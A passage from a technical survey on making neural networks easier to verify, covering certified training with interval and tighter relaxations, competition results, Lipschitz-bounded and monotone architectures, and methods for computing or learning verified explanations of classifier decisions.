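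The second property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the final bound is as a function of the weights. The line that bounds an unstable ReLU from above has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on its input. Each layer's bounds are used to compute the slopes in the next layer, so the final bound becomes a complicated function of the weights, and a gradient step that should reduce the loss may raise it. Interval bounds depend on the weights in a much simpler way, through sums of absolute values and a cut-off at zero.

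Jovanović and colleagues compared several relaxations and found that these two properties could account for the drop in provable accuracy. They also tried to repair the tight relaxations, but improving one property usually worsened another. Their explanation is plausible, but the relaxations differ in several ways at once, so these experiments don't isolate the cause.

A more direct test is to keep a tight relaxation and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them,

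L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + σξ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, ξ is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. The average is smooth even where L jumps. One of their two algorithms estimates the gradient from loss values alone, so it also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient, but it needs so many evaluations that it is practical only for small networks. The other averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights and is much cheaper. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the established methods in many settings on the same architecture. This is the best evidence that optimisation causes much of the problem, because the bounds stay the same and only the shape of the loss changes.

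Intervals also become much tighter during training. In a network with two linear layers, an input might reach the output through two hidden neurons, with path weights of 3 and −2. The true effect of the input is 3 − 2 = 1, but the interval calculation uses 3 + 2 = 5. The two agree only if all paths from an input to an output have the same sign. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) derive exact conditions of this kind in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, and show that interval training moves networks towards them. These conditions strongly restrict the weights, which helps to explain why interval training reduces accuracy. In the paper's experiments, tight intervals were neither necessary nor sufficient for high provable accuracy, so a method that avoids this restriction could in principle improve both ordinary and provable accuracy.

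### What intervals can and cannot express

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function f on a bounded, closed set and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on any box B in the set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on B. This is an encouraging sign that the networks on which intervals work, even if they form a narrow class, are rich enough for real tasks.

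The construction cuts the function f horizontally into thin layers and builds each layer from small bumps on a grid, clipped to the thickness of the layer. On a given box, layers below the minimum of f are completely full and layers above its maximum are empty, and interval bounds are precise for both. The imprecision comes only from the few layers near the minimum and the maximum, and thinner layers reduce it. However, the network can become very large, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem also doesn't show how to find such a network by training on data.

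*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that a ReLU network can compute any piecewise linear function of one input with exact interval bounds if the function only rises or only falls, but not always if it does both. One function without such a network is the distance of z from 0.5. The second toy network computes this distance, and interval bounds overestimate its maximum. The theorem implies that every other ReLU network for this function also has such errors on at least one input interval.

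Tighter relaxations can handle that function, but they fail on another simple one, the maximum of two inputs x and y. A network can compute it as y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs are between 0 and 1, x − y is between −1 and 1, and the best linear upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on all input boxes, even under the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

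Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove two further limits for classification in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*:

- For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.
- For networks with one hidden layer and any radius α below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from each other that no such network can provably classify with that radius using intervals. The number of points needed is of the order of 1/α.

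The first result does not contradict the universal approximation theorem, which lets one build a network to suit a given function, because here the network is fixed before someone looks for a specification that defeats it. A developer who knows the specification in advance is in a better position, which is an argument for including it in training. The second result is more restrictive in practice, since it rules out shallow networks for some tasks even though the regions do not overlap.

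All these limits apply to a single pass over the whole region. Branching can avoid them, as it did for the second toy network, so a verifier may need only a few splits to prove a network robust when it can't do so with interval bounds alone.

### Do cheap bounds suffice?

The CORA team proposed a competition benchmark to test whether training can make verification fast. All nine networks in the benchmark have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs. The team trained one network for each combination of dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers) and training method (standard, interval or set-based). In 2026 the benchmark had 180 queries and a total time limit of 1.5 hours, or an average of 30 seconds per query.

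The table lists the best results for each year first. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues give totals for each tool but not for each training method.

| Year | Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | 21 | 131 | 28 |
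| 2025 | CORA | 19 | 124 | 37 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 |
| 2026 | CORA | 21 | 119 | 40 |

These totals cannot show whether set-based training beats interval training, or how much either improves on standard training. Most of the specifications are false, since 127 of the 180 queries in 2026 ended in counterexamples. If the queries are divided evenly among the nine networks, only 60 concern standard networks. At least 67 of the counterexamples must then come from the 120 queries on networks trained for robustness, so these networks failed more than half of their queries. The number of counterexamples fell between the two years, which suggests that the queries differed, so the three extra proofs may not reflect better tools.

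SuperSimple, the most informative entry, is a deliberately basic tool that first runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching. It proved 21 queries, compared with 25 for the best tools. Incomplete bounds were therefore enough for most of the specifications that any leading tool could prove, which is the goal of certified training. However, some of those proofs may be for the standard networks, so certified training may not explain the whole result.

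The results are very different for Kaulen's six MTL-IBP networks, which are convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. For the competition he picked 60 queries, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out.

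SuperSimple proved none of these 60 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 27 and found counterexamples for another 11. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may have prevented some proofs, and the selection favours hard queries. But α,β-CROWN had taken less than ten seconds on 12 of the 60 in the earlier run. The newer training methods reduce the pressure for tight intervals, and verifying the resulting networks apparently requires the branching that certified training was meant to avoid.

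Timeouts can also hide which network is better. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen's standard-width network reached a provable accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version reached 60.3%. But verification timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the standard one. If both networks were robust on all the images where verification timed out, the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training, because better training is of limited use when the guarantees are impractical to compute.

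## Architectures that guarantee a property by construction

Certified training encourages tight bounds but cannot ensure they will be tight enough, and its best networks often need a slow complete verifier afterwards. Some architectures instead restrict the weights and activations so that the network has a chosen property whatever parameter values training produces. Answering a query about the property then takes about as long as running the network once or twice.

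### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The constant L limits how much F can amplify a change in its input. For a classifier, F outputs the list of class scores.

If L is known, the scores for one input are enough to prove robustness around it. Let M be the margin, the highest score minus the second highest. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The leading class loses the most ground when its score falls by some amount c while a rival's rises by c. The scores have then moved by √2·c and the gap has shrunk by 2c, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 times the movement of the scores, or √2·L·r. The decision cannot change while this is less than M, which gives the certified radius

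r = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.9 and L = 1, the radius is 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64. For an MNIST image, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.64, or all 784 pixels by about 0.023 each, without changing the decision.

A large margin doesn't prove that a network is robust if its Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin is 10.2 but drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

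### Orthogonal layers and sorting

Most standard networks are Lipschitz, and multiplying the constants of their layers gives a valid L. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLUs have a constant of 1. But the product is usually far larger than the network's true constant. The second toy network from the opening section computes the distance of z from 0.5, so its true constant is 1. Its first layer has weights 1 and −1 and its output layer has weights 1 and 1, so each layer can stretch a vector by up to √2. The product is 2, which would halve every certified radius.

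Orthogonal weight matrices avoid much of this error. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each layer has a constant of exactly 1 and no direction shrinks on the way through the network. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- **A penalty** in the training loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so L = 1 is no longer guaranteed.
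- **A formula** turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula takes a square matrix θ and computes exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training can choose the angle freely.
- **A modified optimiser** starts from an orthogonal matrix and only takes steps that keep it orthogonal.

ReLUs still lose information because they set negative values to zero. Sorting activations, such as GroupSort, divide the neurons into small groups and sort the values within each group. This only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length. In the toy example, the first layer can compute (z − 0.5)/√2 and (0.5 − z)/√2. Sorting puts the larger value first, and the output layer subtracts the smaller value from the larger and divides by √2. The result is again the distance of z from 0.5, but now both layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

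These restrictions make the network certifiable but don't make the radii large, so the training loss also has to reward large margins. A common way to do this is to subtract √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius, from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss. As in certified training, the network has to classify correctly with a handicap, but here computing it requires no bound propagation.

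### The largest certified networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. It uses the modified-optimiser approach. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix exponential, which LipNeXt approximates with a few terms of its series. This works well because the steps are small. The approximation errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

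LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

The table compares it with BRONet, a network from 2025. Provable accuracy is given at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. "Generated images" means the training set also contained pictures from an image generator.

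| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

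The largest LipNeXt network reached 22.4% provable accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

These figures are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 results for pixel-wise changes. If an attacker spreads a Euclidean change of 36/255 evenly over all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only about 0.65/255. Earlier experiments allowed every value to change by up to 2/255 or 8/255.

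Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 3 percentage points on ImageNet at the smaller radius. That is the gain over BRONet trained without generated images. Training BRONet with generated images brings it within half a point of LipNeXt, which is 23 times its size, although LipNeXt might also improve with them.

The certificates are only as reliable as the code that computes L. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, another method of this kind. A common method for estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and so too large a radius. LipNeXt doesn't need this estimate, but it trains with 16-bit numbers, so its constant of 1 depends on rounding errors staying small.

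### What a bound on L rules out

A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 cannot represent a score that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1. It can represent that score divided by 10, and dividing all scores by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. The restriction therefore limits the margins but does not directly rule out complicated boundaries between classes. However, training for large margins under this restriction favours simpler boundaries.

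This approach excludes standard attention layers, which transformers such as language models rely on. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its output can change arbitrarily fast when the input is large. Modified attention layers with a finite L exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

As with the proofs about power grids, a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct.

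### Scores that never fall when an input rises

A function is monotone (non-decreasing) if raising any input never lowers the output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that regulations require monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A hospital might also require that a dosing model never recommend less of a weight-based drug for a heavier patient when all else is equal.

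Checking whether an arbitrary trained network is monotonic is coNP-complete, as is proving robustness. Restricting the signs of the weights makes the check unnecessary. The usual sufficient condition, given in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), is that no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases. Raising an input to any layer then never lowers that layer's outputs, so the same holds for the whole network. Training can still adjust unrestricted parameters if the network uses their absolute values as weights. If an input should lower the output, as existing debt should lower a credit score, the developer reverses its sign before feeding it to the network.

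Often only some inputs need the guarantee. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a network whose first layer restricts only the weights on those inputs, and whose later layers all have non-negative weights.

Developers can instead add a penalty to the loss whenever raising an input lowers the output on training data. This leaves the architecture unrestricted but does not guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. *DIM* (2025) measures success by the share of neighbouring predictions in the expected order, which can be high even if the network violates monotonicity between those points. A guarantee requires a complete verifier to search for an input where the slope has the wrong sign. If it finds one, the developer can add the counterexample to the training data or strengthen the penalty, then train again. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing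 Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, warn that this verification can require too much computation to be practical.

### Why two corners are enough

Suppose each input i of a monotone network f can vary between lᵢ and uᵢ. These ranges form a box, and every x in it satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u in every coordinate, so

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

If a network is guaranteed to be monotonic in every input that varies, its lowest and highest outputs over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners, so running it on those corners gives the exact output range. Suppose a credit score rises with income and falls with debt, and an applicant earns between 30,000 and 40,000 dollars and owes between 5,000 and 8,000. The lowest possible score is at an income of 30,000 and a debt of 8,000, and the highest is at 40,000 and 5,000. If inputs without the guarantee can also vary, a verifier still has to search over those.

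*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks as barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that satisfies conditions which prove the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A monotone network cannot represent a risk that is high at both extremes of an input, such as body temperature, where hypothermia and high fever are both dangerous. Monotonicity also doesn't imply robustness, since a credit score could still jump when income rises by a dollar. A Lipschitz bound would prevent that jump but would allow the score to fall slightly when income rises.

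Non-negative weights with ReLUs are more restrictive still. They can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so a credit score could not level off at high incomes. Sartor and colleagues show that alternating ReLUs with their mirror image, min(0, z), removes this limit. For example, the function

max(0, min(0, αz − 0.5) + 1)

is 0 when αz is below −0.5, 1 when it is above 0.5, and rises in between. As α grows, it approaches a step. They prove that with four layers of non-negative weights and alternating activations, a network can approximate any monotone function.

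On heart disease data, their own version of this design reached 94% accuracy, compared with 89% for non-negative weights with sigmoid activations. On loan default data, the two were almost equal, at 65.4% and 65.2%. These experiments compare only methods that enforce monotonicity, so they don't measure how enforcing it affects accuracy. The methods also enforce it for only 2 of 13 inputs in the heart data and 5 of 28 in the loan data.

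### Subtracting one monotone network from another

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, recover functions that both rise and fall by subtracting one monotone network h from another, g. Over a box from l to u, the output lies between

g(l) − h(u) and g(u) − h(l)

This again requires only two runs, but the bounds are no longer exact because they combine values from opposite corners. For example, the distance of z from 0.5 is max(0, z − 0.5) minus min(0, z − 0.5), and neither part decreases as z increases. For z between 0 and 1, the formula gives bounds of 0 and 1, the same as interval arithmetic, although the true maximum is 0.5.

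No other choice of g and h can give a narrower range. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the range is at least as wide as the function's total variation, the sum of its rises and falls. Here the function falls by 0.5 and then rises by 0.5, so the width is at least 1. A poor choice of g and h gives a wider range, so training adds a penalty on the width.

In their tests, this penalty brought the width to within 0.5% of the lower bound. The bounds were orders of magnitude faster to compute than CROWN's. On deep networks, they were also tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, a more precise version of CROWN.

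The architecture was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network in six of seven comparisons. On a pendulum model with eight layers, the share of variance explained fell from 99.3% to 98.7%, so the unexplained share nearly doubled. These were small regression and control problems, so it is unclear whether the design would work for images.

### Encouraging weights of the same sign

In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues use the signs of weights to help an existing verifier instead of replacing it. They prove that interval arithmetic is exact for a sequence of linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign. This condition rules out the paths of opposite sign that made intervals too wide in the earlier example with path weights of 3 and −2. In a similar example from the paper, the output lies between −0.08 and 0.08, but layer-by-layer intervals give −0.28 to 0.28.

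The theorem does not cover ReLUs, but the corner argument still applies, because a layer whose weights all have the same sign, followed by ReLUs, either preserves or reverses the order of its inputs.

Lin and colleagues considered a strict constraint too limiting for training, so they penalised the size of negative weights nine times as strongly as that of positive ones. This left almost no negative weights of any size. They ran the Fast-and-Complete verifier on 200 images per network and measured the share of correctly classified images for which it finished in time.

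On MNIST, this share rose for all three networks tested and reached 90% for networks with two hidden layers, with a 60-second limit. Small penalties reduced accuracy only slightly. With five layers, accuracy fell more and the results varied widely between training runs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 3/255, the share also rose substantially, but accuracy fell somewhat.

This measure counts counterexamples as well as proofs, so a fragile network could score well. Lin and colleagues therefore also attacked the networks. The penalty made ordinary networks more robust on both data sets, but it made MNIST networks already trained with interval bounds somewhat less robust.

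In a network with almost no negative weights, brightening any pixel raises practically every class score. The network can still classify images because its decision depends on differences between scores, and subtracting one score from another brings negative weights back. A robustness proof has to bound these differences. If class A scores 2z and class B scores z, with z between 1 and 2, A always leads by at least 1. But the separate bounds show only that A scores at least 2 and B at most 2, which guarantees a lead of only 0. Exact bounds on every score can therefore still give a loose bound on the difference, for the same reason as in Fingerhut and colleagues' design.

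### Input-convex networks

A ReLU network is convex in its input if all weights after the first layer are non-negative. The first layer's weights can have either sign, so the network doesn't have to be monotone. The toy network for the distance of z from 0.5 is one example. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so standard optimisation methods can efficiently find the network's lowest output over a box. This makes it easy to prove that the output stays above a threshold.

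Proving that the output stays below a threshold is harder. The maximum over a box is always at a corner, but a box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, and without monotonicity there is no general shortcut for finding the right one. The toy network has a single input, so checking z = 0 and z = 1 is enough to find the maximum of 0.5.

If a classifier labels an input "yes" whenever a convex score is below a threshold, the "yes" inputs form a single region without dents or holes, so the classifier cannot label two separate clusters "yes" and the inputs between them "no".

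### How much expressive power can be restored

Supporters of these designs can reply that suitable activations, wider networks and more data recover much of what the restrictions take away. The support for the claim about activations is mainly theoretical. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant, and a later proof that ReLU networks can too if their layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both proofs cover functions with a single output, while a classifier has one output per class. Neither these results nor Sartor and colleagues' theorem extends beyond the permitted class of functions. For example, a monotone network cannot treat both hypothermia and fever as dangerous, whichever monotonicity-preserving activation it uses.

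In practice, the choice among length-preserving activations makes little difference. Hu and colleagues reached 72.7% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 by sorting pairs of values and 73.2% by taking the absolute value of three quarters of the values and leaving the rest unchanged.

Width helps more reliably than depth. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied its parameters by 16 and raised provable accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 layers.

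On the much smaller CIFAR-10, widening a network can lower its provable accuracy. Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised provable accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised these figures to 79.2% and 54.9%, so the extra data helped more than the extra parameters at both radii. Brau and colleagues report an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of provable accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

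## Training ordinary networks to give short explanations

Restricted architectures make some queries easy by ruling out functions that a task may need. With a general architecture, training can still help with explanation queries, either by making each verification query in the search for an explanation faster or by teaching the network to output an explanation along with its decision.

### One explanation, many robustness queries

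The greedy search from the opening section frees one feature at a time, with one verification query for each. Early formal explanations let the freed features take any value. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considered only inputs within a distance ε of the original. Each step of the search is then a local robustness query, which any robustness verifier that can hold some inputs fixed can answer.

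Limiting how far features can change can also shorten the explanation. In an example adapted from the paper, a classifier outputs class 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). If features outside the explanation can take any value, the explanation needs all three features, since setting x₂ or x₃ to 100 breaks the inequality. If each feature can change by at most 1, x₂ + x₃ never exceeds 4, so fixing x₁ alone is sufficient.

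When the verifier times out on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature in the explanation. The final set of features is still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal.

At 10 seconds per query, the search over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes about 2 hours and 11 minutes. At 0.5 seconds, it takes about six and a half minutes. Stability training produced a speed-up almost this large in one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST experiments. But every pixel could change in that experiment's queries, whereas the explanation search starts by letting one pixel change and gradually frees more. Its early queries should be easy, and the later ones are probably the hardest, because freeing one more pixel may be enough to change the decision.

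A better search also needs fewer queries. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a tool that tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the verifier cannot prove it irrelevant. One of its two batch methods needs between 10 and 1,566 queries for 784 pixels, depending on how many are irrelevant. VeriX+ also bounds the effect of each pixel separately and starts with the pixels that seem to matter least. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, these and other changes cut the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels.

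### The size of network within reach

Ignatiev and colleagues computed explanations for networks with about 20 ReLUs. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues used text classifiers with 1,300 to 18,000 parameters, and some of their searches timed out. Huang and Marques-Silva used the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, so each explanation took five queries, with a limit of 80 minutes per query.

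Images need far more queries. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), the predecessor of VeriX+, let each MNIST pixel change by up to 5% of its range. Its explanations contained 181 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to find. With an incomplete verifier, which did not branch, the search took 106 seconds but returned 331 pixels. The network was the same, so the extra 150 pixels were included only because the verifier could not prove them irrelevant. Training a network to be easier to verify could therefore shorten the explanations that a search finds, even if the network's decisions depend on the same pixels as before.

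De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that provably subset-minimal explanations are practical to compute only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Proving minimality requires finding a counterexample for every feature in the explanation, which is hard when there are hundreds. They also ran the standard search on networks from certified training, which had about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the search ran for several hours per image without finding a counterexample, and every pixel in the resulting explanations was included because a query timed out.

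They therefore propose an explanation that records what the verifier managed to establish. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts features into three groups:

- **Invariants**, which the verifier proves can all change together without affecting the decision.
- **Counterfactuals**, for which it finds a change that alters the decision.
- **Unknowns**, for which it times out.

The standard search fixes a feature after a timeout. FaVeX lets that feature keep varying in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. FaVeX then found counterexamples even on the largest networks. For one MNIST digit, the counterfactual pixels covered a small area and suggested a recognisable way to turn the digit into another.

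However, a counterfactual pixel may be dispensable. In the paper's example with nine features, the standard search times out on feature 7, holds it fixed, and then proves feature 8 irrelevant. FaVeX lets feature 7 vary and finds a counterexample for feature 8. The decision therefore depends on feature 8 only if feature 7 can change too.

### Do robust networks have shorter explanations?

Wu and colleagues used VeriX+ to compare two small MNIST networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Their test accuracies were similar, at 93.8% and 92.9%. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation when each pixel could change by 5%.

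| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, classified correctly | 177 | 128 |
| Original, misclassified | 399 | 311 |
| Altered by an attack, classified correctly | 466 | 299 |
| Altered by an attack, misclassified | 562 | 536 |

Adversarial training gave shorter explanations in every row. Wu and colleagues suggest that it teaches a network which pixels carry the key information.

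The averages leave out images that are already robust when every pixel can change. The empty set is a sufficient explanation for such an image, but it doesn't show which pixels matter. This excluded 4% of correctly classified original images for the ordinary network and 52% for the adversarially trained one. If the excluded images were counted as having explanations of zero pixels, the averages would be about 170 and 61.

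The first row therefore compares nearly all images for one network with the less robust half for the other. This probably understates the effect of adversarial training, since less robust images tend to need longer explanations. But part of the effect follows from the definition, because a network that tolerates larger changes can leave more pixels free at the same ε, whether or not it has learned anything more meaningful about digits. A fairer test would choose a separate ε for each network so that both were robust on the same share of images.

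The comparison covers the size of the explanations but not the time needed to find them, so the evidence for faster explanations still comes from measurements of single robustness queries.

### Networks that output their own explanations

Finding the smallest explanation is intractable in the worst case, even with a fast verifier. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an explanation within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features. They instead propose sufficient subset training, in which the network learns to output an explanation along with its prediction.

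The network has the usual class scores h₁(x) and a second output h₂(x) with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Both outputs share the same hidden layers. Features whose number is at least 0.5 form the explanation S. Training then runs the network twice:

1. The first pass gives the class scores and S.
2. A masking step keeps the features in S and replaces the others with new values z.
3. The second pass classifies this masked input.

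The training loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred is the ordinary classification loss. L_faith is low when the second pass gives the same class as the first. L_card is the sum of the numbers in h₂(x), so minimizing it lowers them and makes S smaller. For example, if an input has three features with the numbers 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, S contains the first and third, and L_card is 1.7. Without L_card, the network could select every feature.

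The choice of z determines what "sufficient" means. In baseline masking, z is a fixed value, such as black for a pixel or a special mask token for a word. In probabilistic masking, z is random. In robust masking, an attack searches for the z within ε of the original values that is most likely to change the decision. Only robust masking corresponds to the kind of sufficiency that a verifier can prove.

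Bassan and colleagues tested robust masking on three image collections, with changes of up to 0.12 per pixel. They compared it with three post-hoc methods, which search for an explanation after ordinary training. Each table cell gives the size of the explanation as a share of the image, then the share of explanations that withstood an attack on the remaining pixels.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
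|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42%, 99.3% | 12.99%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.5% | 20.88%, 86.5% | 20.29%, 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.1% | 0.87%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.6% | 60.70%, 92.4% | 78.97%, 90.9% | 267 s |

Sufficient subset training gave both the smallest and the most reliable explanations only on MNIST. On the other two collections, SIS gave smaller explanations and gradient search gave more reliable ones. The post-hoc methods also explained different networks, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the network.

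Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training took about four to seven times as long as ordinary training, with ImageNet taking 80 hours instead of 21. After about 800 explanations, the time saved by not running SIS would equal the extra training time.

For language, Bassan and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, on film reviews (IMDB) and on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (SNLI). With baseline masking, the explanations contained 29% of the words in a review and 39% of those in a sentence pair, and kept the decision in 98% and 96% of cases. SIS gave shorter explanations, with 23% and 13% of the words, and kept the decision for 98% of reviews but only 49% of sentence pairs. With probabilistic masking, the explanations grew to 50% and 54% of the words and kept the decision in about 95% of cases. Accuracy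 fell by less than one point throughout. Each explanation took about a millisecond to produce, compared with 15 seconds or more for the post-hoc methods.

### Producing an explanation and proving it

Sufficient subset training produces an explanation in a forward pass instead of a search, but it doesn't prove that the subset S is sufficient. One more forward pass can check this under baseline masking, because there is only one masked input. Robust masking allows infinitely many masked inputs, and only a verification query can cover them all.

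An attack can prove that an explanation is insufficient, but not that it is sufficient. On ImageNet, the attack changed the decision for 19.1% of the explanations, so those are insufficient. The other 80.9% might be sufficient, or a stronger attack might change the decision for some of them.

A learned explanation could still save a verifier a lot of work. The average MNIST explanation has about 11 pixels. One query can check whether it is sufficient, and if it is, the greedy search needs only 11 more queries to make it subset-minimal. At 10 seconds per query, that takes two minutes instead of more than two hours. If the first query fails or times out, the search has to add pixels or start again. The network used for ImageNet is also far larger than any for which researchers have computed provably minimal explanations.

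### Passing the check without explaining the decision

The training loss rewards small sets that keep the decision unchanged. It does not measure whether those sets are informative to a person, and some results suggest they may not be. Bassan and colleagues tested MNIST explanations from each kind of masking under all three checks. The table gives the share of decisions that stayed the same.

| Masking used in training | Size | Attack on other pixels | Random changes to other pixels | Other pixels black |
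|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.42% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| Probabilistic | 0.65% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Baseline | 23.69% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

An accuracy of 8% to 12% is about what guessing among ten digits would give, so the 5 to 11 pixels selected with probabilistic or robust masking do not identify the digit on their own. They pass the first two checks because those checks change the rest of the image only slightly. When the other pixels turn black, the network needs about 186 pixels.

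Robust masking is also very close to adversarial training, since the attack can change almost every pixel. The network may withstand such changes even when no pixels are fixed, in which case the empty set would pass too. The paper's tables don't include results for the empty set, which would show how much the selected pixels contribute.

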